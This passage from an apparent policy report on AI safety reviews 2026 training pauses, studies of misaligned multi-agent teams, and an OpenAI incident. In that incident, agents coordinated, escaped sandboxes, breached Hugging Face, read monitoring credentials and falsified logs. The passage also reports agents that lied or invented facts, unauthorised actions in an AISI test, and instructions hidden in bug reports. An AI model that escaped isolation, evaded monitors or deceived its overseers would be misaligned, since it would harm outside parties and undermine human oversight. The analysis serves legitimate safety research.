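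Defenders of the training delay can reply that its main benefits don't depend on how long it postpones the next model. According to Constantin, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Stronger security makes it harder for anyone, including an AI system, to steal the model weights. The AI Futures Project also sees value in practising a delay before a longer one becomes necessary.

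Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the six weeks for later stages of training. Others replied that Anthropic had made several sacrifices, and that an employee would probably expose a false claim. An outside check would be better evidence than either argument, and METR's evaluators may be able to provide one because they work inside Anthropic.

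### Capability limits and proposed bans

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that change over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

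Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. The measure is cheap to compute and comes from a single test. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Other measures have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant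 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Some US politicians want outright bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

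The narrower ban doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but it would still have to specify how much help from AI is too much. Amodei describes a spectrum of AI involvement. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. A ban on the whole spectrum would outlaw ordinary programming tools, while a ban on only the far end might take effect after most of the acceleration had happened. Amodei offers the waiting period as an option between the two, because it limits when a company may use a new model for research and doesn't require anyone to judge how much of the work the model did.

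The AI Futures Project would go much further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland argues that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires such an agreement. If negotiations failed, the group would want research to resume as slowly as possible without the US losing to China. For a domestic rule, it would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models for lacking safeguards. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

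Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He also believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster. If other laboratories adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait, that will be evidence for Amodei's view, though such a short wait is fairly easy to copy.

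## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Safety training, tests before release and waiting periods for new models all apply to one model at a time. If safe agents usually make a safe group, a company can mostly trust a system that it builds from well-tested agents. If they don't, somebody also has to test the group and set rules for it, which is much more work.

### A consultancy and a software team

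The most direct test so far comes from Anthropic. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model.

Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy, which had to write a proposal for a client. Each task resembled a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and noted that its most profitable customers often came from lower-income households and certain minority communities. The consultancy's agents, who had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, emailed each other until one of them wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent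 a list of the same roles and told it to simulate their discussions before writing.

A software team handled the other two tasks, with a project manager dividing the work and coding agents approving each other's changes. One task was to write a program that picks 50 news articles from a collection to get as many views as possible. False stories in the collection tended to get more views. The other task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

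Shen and colleagues scored every result for effectiveness and alignment. AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a consulting competition's criteria for effectiveness and eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution for alignment. The alignment score thus measures how well the agents met their developer's standard. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the programs on new data and, depending on the task, measured either views and the share of false articles or costs and missed cases of sepsis.

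On average, the teams were more effective and less aligned than single agents. In the consultancy, the teams scored 2.92 points lower for alignment. One single agent refused to help the bank target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer loans and financial education instead. Its response scored 7 for alignment and 2 for effectiveness. One team proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for alignment and 5.5 for effectiveness.

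Teams still scored 2.27 points lower than single agents on alignment when the researchers left out refusals. Refusals could have explained the whole gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets nearly full marks. People who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings covered 74 proposals, with only one rater for each.

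### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main causes. The first was that the work was divided among the agents, whereas a single agent was given the whole problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them.

The second cause was that agents who objected had little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents willing to continue. This can make refusals much less effective. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 40% of the time. If a team of five agents using that model carries on with whoever is willing, it turns down the job only when all five refuse, which happens 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% of the time if their decisions are independent.

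Reviewers in the software team were too deferential. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the change without comparing it with their own work. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

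That case looks more like a programming mistake than a decision to put profit first. It would have harmed readers either way, but a mistake is easier to fix. The original task limited false articles to 5%, so both the team's program and the single agent's would have failed a final test against the task.

### How far the result reaches

The study's best evidence for relying on single-model training comes from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether it made teams behave more like single agents or just made everyone more cautious. Leaving out the constants, they fitted this equation:

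score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × (team × newer)

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between teams and single agents is β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. The table gives the gaps in alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
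| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The newer model, Opus 4.5, almost closed the gap between single agents and teams on two of the three tasks, with no change to how the teams worked. This fits the evidence that some kinds of safety training carry over to unfamiliar situations. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of both single agents and teams by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same. Teams running the newer model therefore did better than single agents running the older one, and a company may care more about that than about the gap. But averages can hide rare failures, and teams running Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low alignment scores in the scenarios about a car plant and an election.

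Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to that of Opus 4.1, while two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed none. The lack of a gap is hardly reassuring for GPT-4.1, because its single agents scored as badly as its teams. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

The researchers also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements, and found that the structure made little difference. But in all 90, the agents worked by email on consulting jobs with a built-in conflict between profit and ethics. The study therefore provides little evidence about ordinary work without such a conflict, teams designed to pass every constraint on to every agent, or agents with different owners. Shen and colleagues accept that some designs might make teams better aligned than single agents. They claim only that, in at least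 some realistic cases, a model that follows its developer's standard when it works alone can fail to follow it in a team.

### How errors build up

Groups can also fail through ordinary mistakes. If a job has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a job takes 50 steps and agents have a 99% chance of getting each one right, about four jobs in ten will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Raising the success rate to 99.9% per step would leave about 95% of jobs free of errors. If the rate stayed at 99% but a reviewer caught and corrected 80% of the errors at each step, about 90% of jobs would be free of errors.

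Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult jobs, more of the other jobs finish without errors. But an early error can also cause later ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small share of the errors they received.

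Adding agents makes a system more reliable only if they do the same work. If three agents do the same job and each is independently right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right 97% of the time. If they each do a different part of the job, all three have to be right, which happens 73% of the time. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes this point about orchestrators, whose sub-agents usually do different parts of the task and so can't back each other up.

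Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. (This is a different research group from the one that compared the mistakes of 350 models.) In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their results. Agents in a decentralised team debate with each other, those in a centralised team report to an orchestrator, and a hybrid team does some of both.

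| Structure | Extra work caused by coordination failures (single agent = 1) | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% |

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much computation coordination failures wasted. It does not mean that the agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at roughly 10% to 30%, and the average failure rates in the table suggest almost no increase for teams whose agents check each other's work.

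The type of task mattered more than the team's structure. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. At planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. Those tasks required steps in a fixed order, and the teams used much of their budget for messages. One team assigned an agent to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. These results measure competence, so they are relevant to safety only where a mistake would do harm.

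Later studies tracked individual errors through a team. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted error passed from one agent to the next in teams arranged as a chain. Agents connected to several others could receive the error repeatedly, which made them more likely to accept it. For example, if five other agents each independently have a 20% chance of convincing an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

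Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked whether tests of individual agents can predict how a whole team responds to an error. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these responses along the links between agents to predict the team's response. In a simple chain, if one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, 40% reaches the end. Across six team structures, the predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.84.

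This supports the view that a group's behaviour follows from its members' behaviour. However, Yu and colleagues had to test each agent in its role and know which agents exchanged messages, so a developer's test of the model alone would not have been enough. They also used only factual questions and Qwen models, and nobody has shown that ethical lapses spread as predictably.

### Agreeing with a wrong majority

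An agent may abandon a correct answer because the others disagree. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), an early benchmark, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2-7B, on one set of questions fell from 60% to under 1% when its peers supported a wrong answer. The much larger Qwen2-72B fell from 66% to 48%.

More recent results are less dramatic. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned in writing first. In the classic experiments with people, the figure was about 32%.

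However, a dissenter helped the models less than it helps people. In the human experiments, one person who gave the right answer reduced conformity to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues told the models that they and their peers belonged to groups, such as "Group Blue". When the majority was from the model's own group, the model conformed 16.7% of the time. Adding a dissenter from the same group hardly changed this rate, and adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%, even though the dissenter was right.

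This casts some doubt on one remedy that Reid and colleagues list, adding an agent that argues against the majority. Their suggestion to tell each agent to reconsider its own position may work better, since written reasoning removed most of the group effects in Soffer's experiment. Many agents already reason before they act, so they may be less easily swayed than the figures without reasoning suggest.

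Those experiments involved a single exchange, and longer discussions give errors more time to spread. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that discussed whether spiders approach people. At first, four favoured the right answer and three opposed it, and none was very confident. After three rounds they had agreed on the wrong answer, and one agent's stated confidence had risen from 63% to 80%.

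### The contact list in the AI Village

Such a belief can last for days, as it did among the four agents that searched for an invented contact list in 2025. According to *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, the agents were trying to bring 100 people together to celebrate a story they had written. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, had already invented a budget and a phone before it invented the list. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the project's help desk.

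The agents ran for two hours a day, so each spent about eight hours on the four-day search. They eventually held the event, and 23 people came.

One explanation is that the group had one bad member. AI Digest suspected that the search for a venue would have gone much better under one of the Claude models, and it later removed o3 from the village. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, had not invented resources in this way. On this view, better models would solve most of the problem.

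But the other three agents invented much less, and they still believed o3 over the people who corrected them. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar failure in a later game with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a secret saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced timestamped logs of the message, but the agent that had first noticed the admission still apologised for spreading unverified information.

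Tekofsky warns that the village shows only that such things can happen, since it had one copy of each model and no control group. In a few trials, one agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole village. Sharing information sometimes helped, as when agents competing at computer games copied each other's choice of game and scored higher. Emergence AI, a company that sells agents, published simulations of groups of agents in September 2026, but independent researchers would need to repeat them before the results could be strong evidence.

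### What better team design can fix

Teams can also catch errors that a single agent would miss. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of facts established earlier in a task, because the orchestrator combined the agents' work. Misunderstandings between agents caused errors in 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. More channels of communication can therefore undo some of the benefit of checking.

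Structured handoffs, the fixed message formats that help keep out hidden instructions, also prevent some misunderstandings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain English. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with fields for the airport and the class, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask.

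Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request. In the chair-buying system, this would catch the order for 200 cushions. But the check can enforce only what the request contains, so it would not have stopped the consultancy's plan for the bank, which gave the client much of what it had asked for. The check would also need to include the developer's or the company's own rules.

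Using different models is a less certain remedy, because models share many mistakes and because including weaker models may lower a team's accuracy. In tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, though mixed teams that debated as equals scored two points higher.

A more precise approach is to find the agent where help would do the most good. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to choose one agent in each team and gave it documents relevant to the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, using 16% more computation. They tested it on errors they had planted, so the gain may be smaller for mistakes that arise naturally.

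### Testing the whole group

If team design matters this much, a company should test the system it will actually use. But replacing one model creates a system that nobody has tested, and the number of possible systems grows quickly. Four roles with five models to choose from for each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, before anyone varies the instructions, the tools or the links between agents.

Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that fewer than one purchase in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the company would need about 3,000 failure-free runs that resemble real purchases.

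Short tests also miss failures that develop over days. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests of conformity measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not how hard the agent is to correct afterwards, which was the main problem in the AI Village. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the village's agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation.

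An experiment that could settle the question for teams with one owner would extend the Anthropic study:

1. Researchers choose several current models that differ in how safely they behave alone.
2. They give the same tasks to single agents and to teams, with equal information, tools and computing budgets. Some tasks involve a conflict between profit and ethics, and others are ordinary work lasting several days.
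3. They vary one feature of the teams at a time, such as whether every agent sees the full request, whether one objection can stop the work, and whether a separate agent checks the result.
4. Before running the teams, they publish a prediction of each team's score, based on how its members behave alone.
5. Graders who don't know which system produced a result score it.

If the predictions were accurate for new tasks and every reasonable design, testing single models would be enough for most purposes. If teams of the same model differed widely between designs, companies would have to test each design. The work of Yu and colleagues suggests a result in between, in which researchers can predict a team's behaviour after testing each agent in its role, which would take far less testing than trying every combination. The third step would also show whether the Anthropic teams did worse because each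 agent saw too little of the problem or because the agents didn't have to take objections into account.

None of this would settle whether safe agents make a safe group in markets where the agents belong to strangers, or whether a large network could develop the general abilities that the patchwork hypothesis predicts. To answer these questions, the shared test environments now in development would have to let agents from many companies run for weeks, free to copy, cheat and change partners as they could in a real market.

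## Whether isolation and monitoring hold against capable agents

A company that can't predict how a group of agents will behave can still limit what the agents can reach and watch what they do. Supporters of this approach point out that a sandbox works whether an agent has been badly trained or hijacked. Sceptics reply that the people who write sandboxes and monitors make mistakes, and that agents are becoming very good at finding mistakes in software.

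Much of the argument is now about an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, agents that the company meant to keep separate communicated with each other, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

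The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account of the incident. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the tests took no part.

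### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI runs such tests to find out the most a model can do, so it removes some of the protections that its customers' agents have.

| Safeguard | Status in the July tests |
|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each agent | On |
| A block on direct internet access | On, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet |
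| Security alerts for the research network | On |
| Filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Off |
| The standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products | Not used |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Not used |
| Monitoring of the agents' chain of thought | Not running |

Turning off the filters made sense because tests can't show whether a model is able to do a task if filters stop it from trying. The July tests, which already had fewer protections than usual, also lacked chain-of-thought monitoring. The same reason doesn't apply there, since a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't change the test score. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of leading models and the training of those models, which it considered the riskiest work.

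A shared software service also weakened the isolation. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all depended on this service, which did not keep the agents' activity separate. Until early July, many agents also used the same login for it.

### Six weeks of warnings

The first warning came more than six weeks before the breach, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
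|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared login, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
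| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | They stopped the tests, and a day later they connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says this was partly because different people knew different parts of what had happened. On-call staff found the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for the response were not clearly aware that it existed or that it was important.

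OpenAI also treated the early signs as security problems. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The usual response to a security problem is to find the flaw, fix it and restore the service. The staff did this competently on 5 July, but then they restarted the tests with the same kind of agents, which still had the same reasons to look for another flaw.

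The nature of the test probably made things worse, because signs of hacking are easy to mistake for a hacking test working as planned. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. This suggests that the staff on call in June had little guidance on these points.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

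### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran some of the records through the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

OpenAI reports that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure "can" fall a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its products. That wording may describe the best case rather than the average. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. It also attributes the fall to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to that of its coding agent, Codex, in another.

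Even a true hundredfold fall may not be enough when a company runs agents in such numbers. Suppose a test has 20,000 agents, and one in 1,000 would find a way out. About 20 agents escape. If the rate falls to one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance that at least one escapes is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Over ten such tests, the chance rises to about 86%. These figures assume that agents succeed or fail independently. But in July the agents shared what they found, so a single success could help hundreds of others.

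All of these results are weaker than they look because they benefit from hindsight. If a company pays a false invoice and then writes a rule to catch invoices like it, the rule will work perfectly on that invoice, but this is little evidence of how well it will catch the next fraud. OpenAI acknowledges that it used findings from its investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour in the incident. It doesn't say how well the monitor would have done without them.

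OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every agent in every hacking test would have raised the alarm in time too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. The staff who received a real alarm on 27 June didn't know that it mattered, as anyone reviewing a replay would, and they let the test continue.

The July agents were also fairly easy to catch, because they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators had. Until somebody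 explains this, it seems safer not to rely on a monitor that sees only the agents' actions.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings about the incident, but it doesn't say whether they checked these tests of its safeguards. Wijk and colleagues did not check the tests, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, which also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say they know of no important redactions beyond those their report describes. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the protections in its products work, but the finding about the monitor is awkward for the company because it implies that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with a method it was already using elsewhere.

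OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The company published those tests seven months before the breach, so it could not have fitted them to what happened. The tests support monitoring reasoning in general, but they don't show that a monitor would have worked on hundreds of cooperating agents, or that staff would have acted on its alarms.

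### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the whole group of machines. OpenAI is also removing or restricting the services that agents share, and adding decoys that raise an alarm if an agent accesses them. It plans to have its own models attack these defences continuously, because ordinary system changes can reopen gaps that engineers have closed.

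A second layer of protection, like a second monitor, helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. In July, the shared software service let agents communicate and reach the internet, so one weak component undermined two protections.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is now required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, during all reinforcement learning and all tests in which they can use tools. For the more capable Astra class, it is required for every use with tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools by November. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

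The most important change may be a new rule for top-priority alerts. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. In July, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A pause within an hour of detection would therefore have been soon enough, though the margin will shrink if agents get faster. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

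The rule applies only to the most severe alerts. The alarm on 27 June came from an ordinary security tool, and somebody would still have had to recognise that it was serious before the rule applied. OpenAI is writing definitions of severity that include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover that case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The other reason was Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. Both reasons bear on whether isolation holds, since a model that is better at attacking computers in general is also better at attacking the computer that confines it.

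### Two products without basic controls

Some companies that sell agents have far fewer security specialists than OpenAI. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests that an IBM Research team ran on commercial agent products in 2025. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. One product helped programmers fix bugs, and the other let customers build their own chatbot agents. The testers were able to run their own commands on the systems behind both.

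They found that several basic controls were missing:

- Neither product had a proper sandbox around the code that its agents ran.
- Neither limited the agents' outgoing network connections.
- Both gave agents more access than they needed. The bug-fixing assistant, for example, could reach stored copies of other projects that used it.
- The chatbot platform left internal certificates and addresses where agents could find them, and it kept data from one session to the next.
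- The agents' reasoning and actions did not always appear in a log.

The developers had relied on other protections. The team behind the bug-fixing assistant argued that users who asked it to look at a problem had consented to everything it did. But an outsider could hide instructions in the problem's description where the user would not see them, so the user's consent offered little protection. The developers also trusted the security of their existing cloud systems, but those systems monitored for attacks from outside, and an agent's actions appeared to come from a trusted service inside the company.

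The tests covered only two products, and both may have improved since 2025. The attackers were people, so the tests didn't measure whether a capable agent could get past good controls. Still, they showed that companies with formal security reviews had released agents without controls that engineers have recommended for decades.

People may not use the available controls well. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as it stood in February 2026. It had many defences, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. Its permission rules applied at so many levels that users could easily set them wrongly. The researchers want developers to be able to add a ready-made, secure sandbox without first becoming security experts.

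### Unused safeguards or unbeatable agents

The penetration tests fit the more hopeful explanation of what happened in July, that OpenAI failed to use safeguards it already knew about. Its agents shared a login and a service, its best monitor was not running, and its staff had enough information to stop the test two weeks before the breach.

A second incident that month supports this explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several companies' models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters, and had no monitor designed to watch the test live. Staff stopped everything within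 about an hour of a security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Several careful organisations may have made similar mistakes within months of each other because they all set their safeguards for weaker models.

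The sceptics argue that sufficiently able agents will find whatever flaws the designers missed. Their best evidence comes from the days after the outage on 5 July. OpenAI's staff knew by then that agents had taken over the shared service, so they rebuilt it, closed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within a day and soon had a new way to communicate. The agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about, so nobody could have planned to fix them.

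Those who are hopeful about isolation can rightly answer that good isolation would have removed the shared service, which OpenAI left in place until later that month. But agents need some connection to the outside world to be useful, and each connection gives them another piece of software to search for flaws. Sceptics can also point out that the secrets agents could read included monitoring credentials. If agents can reach the monitoring system, they may be able to disable it.

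The hopeful explanation seems better for July, but much less convincing as a forecast. Stopping the test on 27 June would very probably have prevented the breach. However, OpenAI tried isolation, repaired it and saw it fail again within days, and has since concluded that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models. It never tried chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests, so the incident provides almost no direct evidence about whether monitoring would work. The case for combining the two is strong, but it rests mainly on the argument that agents would have to defeat both at once.

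### A test that could settle it

An advance trial could separate the two explanations by applying all the known safeguards properly and then seeing whether stronger agents still get out.

1. The company fixes every setting before the trial, including the monitor's threshold and the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, and gives a copy to outside evaluators.
2. The evaluators build a replica of the research environment on machines with no connection to any real network. It includes an imitation internet with decoy companies on it.
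3. They run thousands of agents with large computing budgets, and some of the tasks are impossible. These were the conditions in July.
4. In some runs, they secretly weaken one layer of the defences, to see whether the remaining layers hold. This stands in for the flaws that nobody has found yet.
5. Alerts go to the staff who are normally on call, mixed with alerts from ordinary work, and the staff don't know which come from the trial.
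6. The evaluators repeat the trial with several models of increasing ability and leave the safeguards unchanged.

If escapes were rare for every model and staff paused the runs in time, what happened in July would look like a failure to use known methods. If escapes became more common as models improved, the sceptics would be right that good practice only delays escapes. The fifth step is as important as the others because the failure on 27 June was a human decision, and replaying old records can't test human decisions.

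Such a trial would need many repetitions. Agents in the same run can help each other, so each run counts as one observation however many agents it has. Even 30 runs without an escape would show only that escapes happen in fewer than about one run in ten. The agents might also recognise the imitation internet and behave differently there. Researchers would find this hard to rule out, because AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

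Outside evaluators are now in a better position to run something like this. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, working inside the company, would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their results will be much stronger evidence than the replays if the evaluators can choose their own attacks and publish what they find, including any escapes.

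## Who can act and who is liable

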